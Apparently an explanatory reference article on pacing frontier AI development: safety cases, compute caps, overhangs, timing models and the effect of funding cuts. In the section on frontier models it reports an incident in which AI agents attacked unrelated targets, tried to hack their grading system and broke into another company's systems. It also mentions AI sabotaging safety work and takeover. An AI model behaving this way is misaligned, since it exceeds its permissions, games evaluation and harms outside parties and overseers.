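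Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let progress continue. Companies might then go on much as before, but with official approval. Westover also objects that a company with poor security can cause harm without deploying a dangerous model, if somebody steals its algorithms.

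The AI Futures Project now favours limits on compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute. They estimate that this would delay an explosive rise in AI capabilities by a year if it began in January 2027. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a longer-lasting agreement.

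The measures that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November would cause a shorter delay. He suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if this wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it throughout the takeoff period.

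Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's modelling suggests this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though that is probably a slight underestimate. The main purpose was to gain time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to Amodei's announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Those improvements could be worth much more than a three-day delay.

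### Does safety research need frontier models?

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would not have been worthwhile because the models of that time were too weak. They couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. Some opponents of the pause proposed in 2023 argued similarly that alignment researchers improve their methods by trying them and seeing them fail, and that a pause would have limited their experiments to GPT-4 and weaker models.

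The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is decent evidence for this view. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack into the system that graded their work. Researchers could hardly have observed this behavior in models that couldn't hack or work in groups. According to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less serious incidents. These incidents help researchers see what they need to prevent, but they still have to work out how to prevent it.

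The trouble with Amodei's argument is that it may always justify putting off a slowdown. If the models of 2026 are more informative than those of 2023, the models of 2028 will presumably be more informative still. The decision to wait should depend on how much researchers gain by waiting, compared with the risk they accept in the meantime.

Gan tests this by supposing that safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period, while half of the early findings lose their value. In the 18-month scenario, the best time to start a 12-month pause is then month 9, but waiting until then lowers the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for starting immediately. If the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, waiting gains about 6 points. If only one of the two assumptions holds in the 18-month scenario, starting immediately is best or almost as good. So even if Amodei is right that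 better models make research more productive, there isn't much to gain from waiting once AI can automate software engineering, and a pause that comes too late can do harm.

By the same reasoning, a pause in 2023 would mostly have been wasted, because researchers would have learned little from the weak models they had. But weak models also pose little danger during a pause.

One reason to want more time is that researchers don't understand the models they already have. In 2025, Amodei wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him interpretability was on the right track, but that AI as a whole was further ahead and advancing very quickly. A slowdown would give interpretability research a chance to catch up, even if researchers had only existing models to study.

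### Using AI to do the research

A year's delay could be worth much more if AI systems do the safety research. The Institute for Progress describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time (five to seven days).

That result is impressive, but it compares AI with two people on one problem where researchers could measure improvement. The institute itself notes that AI might get better at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, without getting equally good at tasks whose answers are hard to check. Some of the hardest safety questions are hard to check, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests would still behave well if it could take power.

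*AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* accepts that vast quantities of AI labour might help developers show that a more capable model is safe, but they would also need to know that the AIs doing the work hadn't sabotaged it. It may be much easier to make a model that has an 80% chance of being safe than to become very confident that it is safe. Lifland calls the companies' plans for automating safety research "nebulous".

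AI can also speed up capability research, so much depends on how companies divide their effort, and there is little hard information about this. Gan assumes a ten-to-one split between capability and safety research. Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with a company that spends 64% on capability research and 4% on all other research, and they would like to change those shares to 19% and 11%. Neither split comes from measurements of a real company.

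*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI development, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Without something like this, outsiders can't tell whether a company that promises to use a slowdown for safety is doing so. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. He gives no figure, so it is hard to say how much this changes the balance between the two.

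### What happens when the slowdown ends?

A slowdown might lead to a sudden jump in AI progress when it ends, if companies keep buying chips and finding better algorithms while a limit holds back their models. This unused capacity is called a compute overhang. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to slowing AI, arguing that overhangs in both compute and algorithms would make it easier for a future misaligned AI to take over. Lifland and colleagues similarly worry that a very fast takeoff could follow if an international agreement collapsed, and they describe the compute that such an agreement leaves idle as "dry tinder".

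The effect could be large. In Gan's scenario, a lab that pauses for 12 months at the start while its compute keeps growing resumes with four times as much compute. It reaches the end of the takeoff period, when the most dangerous models arrive, only 5.2 months late.

This makes the lab safer in Gan's model, because it passes through the dangerous later levels more quickly and so spends less time exposed to state hazard. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. But Gan assumes that the danger of an advance depends only on its size, not its speed. Gan acknowledges that if the same advance is more dangerous when a lab makes it quickly, catching up after a pause could raise the risk. Speed probably does matter, since people need time to test each model and to react when something goes wrong. Shah's objection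 therefore remains serious despite Gan's result.

An overhang can also make an agreement less stable. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a mutual pause to 5.7 months after both sides have kept to it for two years. If one side then cheats, the other has much less time to notice and respond.

Some supporters of a pause reply that a proper one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and wouldn't end until there was a consensus that continuing was safe. That would deal with the overhang if everyone kept to it. But the worry is mainly about pauses that fail, and nobody can guarantee that a pause will last long enough.

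The size of the overhang depends on what people slow down. A ban on capability research leaves investors free to keep building data centres, and all that compute is available for research when the ban ends. If investors buy fewer chips, less compute accumulates. If compute stays flat during Gan's 12-month pause and the lab then resumes its earlier path, the full 12-month delay remains. On this point, putting less money into chips has a clear advantage over banning research, but it doesn't prevent an overhang in algorithms or affect the chips that companies already own.

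Less compute would also mean less for safety research. Learning first and then replaying works well partly because, as compute grows, the lab can develop its models with a small share of it and use the rest for safety. In a version of Gan's model where all the danger is state hazard, the plan requires safety research to be about 3% more productive than the theoretical minimum if compute keeps doubling every six months, and about 17% more productive if compute doesn't grow. If those figures are roughly right, the lost compute is a small drawback compared with the benefit of a smaller overhang.

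Requiring companies to use their chips to serve customers doesn't solve the problem, because they can move the same chips back to research later. A government could gradually raise the share of chips that companies may use for research instead of lifting the limit all at once, but that only works if it still controls how the slowdown ends.

### Could rules slow safety work more?

Critics of regulation point out that a slowdown is useful only if safety research slows less than capability research. New rules might slow safety research more, because safety teams, like everyone else, would have a lot of legal and compliance work to do. The rules might also bind companies that say they are building AGI and miss others that do similar work but describe their products as ordinary tools.

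In the table above, a pause that sends all compute to customers produces less than a quarter of the benefit of one that moves capability compute to safety research. The first kind of pause produces any learning only because Gan assumes that the lab would still learn at half its usual speed from models already in use. If red tape slowed that learning too, the benefit would be even smaller.

Exempting safety research would require someone to decide what counts as safety research. Lifland and colleagues expect most research to mix safety and capability work, and companies know much more about it than regulators do. They would therefore make companies publish the code and results of any work whose compute counts towards the safety minimum. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

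If companies had to publish everything, they might keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them, and researchers would learn less about the models that matter. Lifland and colleagues would start by requiring companies to spend at least about 5% of their compute on safety research, a share low enough to tolerate even if companies effectively spent all of it on capability. Auditors could let companies withhold sensitive details. The government would raise the minimum to about 25% once the arrangement produced more safety progress than capability progress.

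Policies that favor safety research can still reduce risk even if some of that research helps capability. When Gan assumes that a fifth of safety compute also advances capability, minimum shares for safety lower the probability of catastrophe by 59 percentage points, and the pause with safety research lowers it by 49. The cap on monthly risk raises it by 24 points. Lifland and colleagues also worry that such a cap rewards companies for keeping near-term risk low and may give them too little reason to do alignment research that takes years to produce results.

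## What would be lost by delay?

Slowing AI down would also postpone whatever good it does. If advanced AI will cure diseases and make people richer, then with a delay more people will die before the cures arrive, and people will stay poorer for longer. This would be true even if no rival country took the lead in the meantime. About 170,000 people already die every day, though supporters of a slowdown sometimes write as if the world were safe until AI makes it dangerous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

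There is also a general presumption in favour of technological progress. American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, according to *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), and nobody in 1870 could have listed the inventions behind that rise. On this view, anyone who wants to hold back a technology has to show that it is unusually dangerous, because nobody can say in advance what the world would be giving up. A short pause could also become a long one. Bostrom worries that the people in charge would rarely be very old or very ill, so each new group would have its own reasons to wait a little longer.

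The presumption has a good record, but that record comes from technologies whose failures people survived and learned from, so it is much weaker evidence about a technology that might kill everyone.

### Bostrom's case for speed

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy as long as

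(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so launching is worthwhile on this measure at any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Hardly anyone who wants pacing proposes never building superintelligence, so it is more useful to ask how long to wait. Bostrom supposes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. His formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

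(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines (0.105 if it falls by 10% a year). With a 10% yearly fall, people should launch once the risk is down to about 19%. If the risk halves every year, they should wait until it is about 3%. This table from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has the best delays for various starting risks:

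| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

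Long waits make sense only if the risk starts high and research lowers it at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if research barely lowers the risk, and doesn't need to last long if research lowers it quickly.

The answer can also depend heavily on how people value their own future. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years, because the extra centuries of life count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best again.

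Bostrom argues that safety research will go fastest once AGI exists and researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%. Research lowers the risk at 5% a year until AGI arrives, then at 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for another year. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. If developers could also choose when it arrives, they should build it at once and pause for 1.3 years, which means launching 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise could. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. That description fits the advice to build AGI quickly, but not the advice to pause before launching it.

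Hurrying to AGI in order to pause there is much less worthwhile if studying AGI is itself risky. This scenario assumes that the AI can cause a catastrophe only when somebody launches it, so developers can safely study it for a year before then. But the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 ran on models that OpenAI had not released. In Gan's model, too, the most capable systems are the most dangerous ones to keep running during a pause.

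Living people also differ in how much they would gain from an earlier launch. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose if superintelligence goes wrong, and the old and ill have less time to wait for it to become safer. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best launch date earlier still. Somebody who thinks that years beyond 70 add little to a life would want a much later date. Bostrom rejects that view because people's weariness with old age may come from illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

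### What a year's delay costs in lives

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all these deaths, that a slowdown would delay it by one year, and that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. The delay would then lead to 62 million deaths, but it would save 82 million lives in expectation for each percentage point by which it lowered the risk of catastrophe. The lives lost and saved would be equal if the delay lowered the risk by about 0.76 percentage points (62/82).

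If AI would eventually prevent only a quarter of deaths, about 15.5 million people would die because of the delay, and it would have to lower the risk by only 0.19 percentage points to break even. Lifland expects Amodei's proposed waits to delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Even if AI would prevent every death, those waits would have to lower the risk by only about 0.13 percentage points.

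The example counts all deaths alike, which favours speed. Most people who die in a given year are old, and they lose less than a young person would unless AI could make them young again. But the example also understates the loss from delay, because it ignores everything AI might do for people besides keeping them alive.

The break-even reduction of 0.76 points is harder to reach if the risk is small. Somebody who puts the whole risk at 1% would need a year of research to remove three quarters of it, and could reasonably refuse the delay. The one-year pauses in Gan's main scenario lower the risk by 12 or 55 points, depending on how companies use the freed compute. Both figures are far above the break-even point, even if the loss of control that Gan models would kill only some of the population. But if safety research is only a quarter as productive as in that scenario, a cap on monthly risk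 makes catastrophe more likely, so the delay causes deaths without preventing any.

The death rate also affects Bostrom's timing model, which gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year so that life expectancy is 40 years. The actual rate is about 1 in 130, because most people alive today will die decades from now. Fewer than a third as many people would therefore die during a short delay as his model assumes. Using the actual rate in his formula raises the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less allowing for the ageing of today's population. His finding that the best delays are usually modest depends a good deal on this simplified death rate.

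### People who do not exist yet

More than twenty years earlier, Bostrom (2003) had argued for patience in *Astronomical Waste*, which estimated how many people could live around the stars of the local supercluster of galaxies. Even on his most conservative assumptions, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Extinction would still be far worse than delay, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of that time. Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, since 10 million years is one percent of a billion.

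The two papers are consistent because they consider the interests of different groups of people. The earlier paper already said that someone who cares only about people who exist, or who will exist anyway, has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of those people dying of old age first, and should therefore care about speed. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he does not endorse this person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and wanted to find out what it implies.

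Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that living people want not only long, pleasant lives but also for their children to be happy and the world not to end, so a calculation that leaves out these wishes misrepresents even the people it is supposed to serve. Bostrom answered that although concern for children favours waiting, concern for parents favours speed. His answer did not address the wish that the world not end, which he thought belonged in a separate analysis. Another commenter doubted that people care much about the distant future, given falling birth rates and how little they do to limit climate change. That may be true, but people who care little about how many humans are alive in a thousand years can still care a great deal whether there are any.

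If the loss from extinction also includes even one future generation, as large as today's population, the break-even point for a year's delay falls by half, from 0.76 to 0.38 points.

### Does AI bring more income or more years?

Faster economic growth is the other large benefit that a slowdown would postpone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for it. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year, and this ratio rises as people get richer. In Jones's model, people should keep using the AI until the ratio reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

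How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If its value falls slowly (logarithmic utility), people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If its value falls faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is only 5, so they should not start at all.

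Jones also calculates the largest one-time extinction risk worth taking, depending on what AI does for survivors. A higher risk-aversion coefficient means extra income loses its value faster.

| What AI brings | Coefficient 1.01 | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite income | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
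| Infinite income and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite income justifies very little risk, because there is a limit to how much good money can do anyone. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, justifies far more risk. Extra years of life are the same kind of thing as the lives at risk, so they don't lose value the way extra income does. The economic case for speed therefore depends mostly on medical advances. If AI made people richer without making them live longer, even a small risk of extinction would outweigh the growth.

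These limits concern whether to use AI at all. Jones notes that it may be better to wait if safety work can lower the risk first. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* extends the model to pauses. After he corrected an error in the code in 2025, pausing was the best option under the model in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse.

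In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk, even if future generations are given no weight. Jones considers spending rather than delay, but a slowdown that cost 1% of GDP a year would pass the same test if it reduced the risk as effectively.

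### What customers would give up

Gan calculates that customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years under the plan that starts with a year of safety research alone, if the plan has to work even when that research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. If people know that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, customers would lose 4.1% under a plan in which the lab spends 7.5 months on safety research alone, then gives 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Each plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe at the lowest productivity it has to allow for. Evidence that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes would therefore cut customers' losses by about two thirds.

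The five-year losses look small partly because compute grows so fast that services in the later years far exceed those in the early ones. Over two years, customers lose all of these services under the first plan and about half under the second. Few companies could survive that without help. The percentages also leave out the chance that a catastrophe would end the services.

The Institute for Progress replies that its version of pacing need not slow innovation overall. Companies could use the chips and staff they take off the riskiest research to serve more customers, to build applications such as AlphaFold (an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins), or to work on safety and on society's defences. The institute expects huge gains from wider use of existing AI.

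Gan's assumptions allow a rough test of this. In the model, the value of services rises with the square root of both the compute that serves customers and the quality of the AI models. Customers get 45% of compute at full speed, so giving them all of it would immediately raise the value of services by about half. But the better AI models at the end of the takeoff period would more than triple it, and those would arrive later. Moving compute to customers therefore makes up for only part of what they lose.

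The uses that the Institute for Progress recommends also compete with each other, since the pause that lowers the risk most in Gan's scenario gives customers nothing extra. It is far from obvious that people who automate AI research would be equally good at developing medicines. The institute leaves open where the resources would do the most good and whether the government should try to influence this.

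Reallocation would be most valuable in medicine, where delay does the most harm. Bostrom finds that if death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch, the best pause in his five-year scenario, with a starting risk of 50%, would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3. He doubts that AI short of AGI could achieve anything close to this quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients worldwide. Smaller improvements would still reduce the harm done by waiting.

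### If AI is a normal technology

Some people think there is no need to slow AI deliberately. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Researchers may find new methods quickly, but somebody has to turn them into useful products, and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, which would give people time to notice harms and correct them. To deal with the dangers, they would rely mainly on resilience, meaning that society prepares to withstand and recover from failures and attacks. They think restricting who may build powerful AI would weaken resilience, because it would leave everyone dependent on a few companies.

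Resilience is worth having whether or not AI turns out to be normal, and the Institute for Progress also recommends investing in it, particularly against cyberattacks and biological threats. But resilience may fail where attack is easier than defence. The institute points out that models can already design working viral genomes, and that people might not be able to develop countermeasures in time. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories also offers little protection against accidents inside AI companies, which hand more of their research to AI with each new generation of models.

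Slow adoption also weakens the case against delay. If hospitals take decades to make good use of AI, patients will wait mainly for trials, regulators and reorganisation, so a six-month delay to a frontier model will make little difference to when they get treatment.

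## How much would less money slow AI down?

A funding cut would slow AI a lot if companies need more chips to make progress, and much less if better methods or automated researchers can make up for the missing chips. Estimates vary widely. If compute stopped growing, progress would eventually nearly stop in one forecast, while in Gan's model of racing labs the takeoff period would end about 14 months later than it otherwise would.

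### From money to capability

Companies use research compute to train the models they release and to run experiments that look for better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI put 10% of its research compute into final training runs in 2024 and 90% into experiments. It also cites an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model.

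A company with less money could train smaller models, which would be less capable straight away. It could also run fewer experiments. That would do little harm at first, but algorithmic progress would slow, and later models would gain less capability from each chip. Weaker models would then bring in less money to buy the next generation of chips.

People who doubt that funding cuts would slow AI usually point to algorithmic progress. One common estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, and a recent estimate is that it falls to a tenth. If this continued despite funding cuts, a company that never bought another chip would still have much better models every year.

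*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and more compute for the other 54%. On that split, halving the growth rate of compute would slow AI progress by 27% if algorithms kept improving as before, and by 50% if they slowed in step with compute. If compute stopped growing, progress would continue at just under half its usual rate in the first case and eventually stall in the second.

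There is decent evidence that algorithms depend on compute. Earlier research estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain. They removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Together these improvements gave less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature still left the total below a hundredfold.

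Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that help more as models get bigger. One is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. The other change is a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data. The researchers extrapolate that these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. A company with little compute would have missed most of the benefit.

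The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is huge. The experiments also leave out what companies do to a model after its first stage of training. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing part of recent improvement to those later stages.

Cunningham and colleagues raise a different doubt, which is that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they knew more compute was coming. If they expected no more chips, they would look for other methods and might find some. That seems plausible, so the historical record probably overstates how much a long, predictable cut would slow AI progress.

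### A forecast that ties progress to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how much later AI would reach various milestones if compute grew more slowly. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, which is based on how long software tasks take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours. The 80% horizon is shorter because the model must succeed about 80% of the time.

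METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon is not how long an AI can work alone, and that AI agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. The test tasks are also tidier than most real jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute a company uses for training, and A is the efficiency of its algorithms. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

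Because ideas keep getting harder to find, algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. Over time, their growth rate settles at λ/β times that of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of A × C is proportional to the growth rate of compute. The growth rate of the time horizon is too, provided that each doubling of A × C lengthens the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues infer this from the steady growth of both the time horizon and compute between 2019 and 2025. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

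They test part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so the theory predicts a straight line on a plot of log time horizon against log compute. A single slope explains about 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute, though the line bends slightly at the top. This supports only the first equation. It doesn't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, which is the more doubtful half of the theory and matters most for a funding cut.

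Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the forecast, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows. If returns to compute also diminish, as the bend in the line may indicate, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

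The seven-year figure comes from a scenario with no cuts, in which a company keeps expanding quickly for years and then expands more slowly. An earlier or deeper cut would have a different effect.

The forecast also leaves out researchers. In the second equation only compute limits the search for better algorithms, so adding scientists or copies of an AI would not speed it up. This rules out a runaway in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on the same chips, and Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast applies only until such a runaway begins. Including human researchers in the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute would still slow the time horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%, but including AI researchers could make a large difference.

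### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

The trend behind the forecast has become less steady. METR (2026) originally found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that, with a revised set of tasks, it doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025 but every 131 days since 2023. The time horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year at the first rate and nearly sevenfold at the second.

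Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that three of four measures of capability had accelerated, and linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Automated research therefore needn't be the cause. The measurements are also uncertain for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

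METR looked for more direct evidence by spending 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

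METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

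Even if we rule out training compute, less money could still slow AI by limiting the compute available for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. In the equation Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour without adding compute makes progress only 46% faster. Once Tadepalli counts the growth in research compute, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. On this view, depriving a company of compute would slow it considerably, however good its automated researchers were.

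Automated researchers also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. With a fixed supply of chips, a company would have to choose between running more automated researchers, running their experiments, and training the next model.

A funding cut would slow AI much less if progress became self-sustaining, meaning that it kept accelerating with no growth in compute or staff. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would happen by modeling a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves algorithms further. If the product of these three effects exceeds 1, progress accelerates by itself.

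Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have recently grown at about the same rate, so the return to research is roughly 1. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the capabilities index. For the product to exceed 1, each point must raise research productivity by at least 15% (1/6.5). After the index rose about 16 points, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably exaggerate.

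So AI progress was probably not self-sustaining as of September 2026, though the margin isn't large and the loop seems to be getting stronger. It might also strengthen in a way this estimate misses. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI with human experts at choosing experiments, finds that better choices make experimental compute go about 15% further for each point on the index. The gain applies only to experiments that AI directs, so the full effect requires complete automation. But choosing experiments well is a direct substitute for buying chips, and a company short of money would have a strong reason to develop that ability.

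There are reasons to expect slower change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that as ideas get harder to find, AI may need to take over more of the research just to keep progress at its present speed. AI is also still weak at some work that requires judgement. METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

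All this suggests that the proportional rule is too strong for a cut made now, because AI labour seems to contribute something that chips alone don't. The assumption that algorithms would keep improving despite the cut seems even less plausible.

### What the delay looks like in months

Gan's race model gives a useful second estimate because it includes AI's help with its own development. In the model, a lab's speed is research productivity at its current level of capability multiplied by the square root of its research compute, so quadrupling compute only doubles speed. Productivity rises tenfold over the period as better AI helps with the work.

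Every route through the takeoff period requires the same total amount of research, which gives a formula for the arrival date. If T is the length of the period in months and x is the percentage of compute that goes to capability research, then

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The formula includes 12 because compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every 12 months. At x = 50, the share that racing labs choose, T is 18 months. Halving x to 25 multiplies the last term, 1.83, by the square root of 2, giving 2.59. Adding 1 gives 3.59, and T rises to 22.1 months, so losing half its research compute delays a lab by about four months.

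Gan varies the share of compute that goes to research, but a funding cut would mainly reduce how fast total compute grows. Gan's equations also cover that case. The table combines Gan's results with new calculations from those equations.

| What changes | Length of takeoff period | Delay | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 months | None | Gan |
| Research share falls from 50% to 25% | 22.1 months | 4.1 months | Gan |
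| Research share falls from 50% to 7.7% | 30 months | 12 months | Gan |
| Compute doubles every 12 months instead of every 6 | 22.5 months | 4.5 months | This reference |
| Compute stops growing at the start | 31.7 months | 13.7 months | This reference |
| Compute stops growing after a year | 19.2 months | 1.2 months | This reference |

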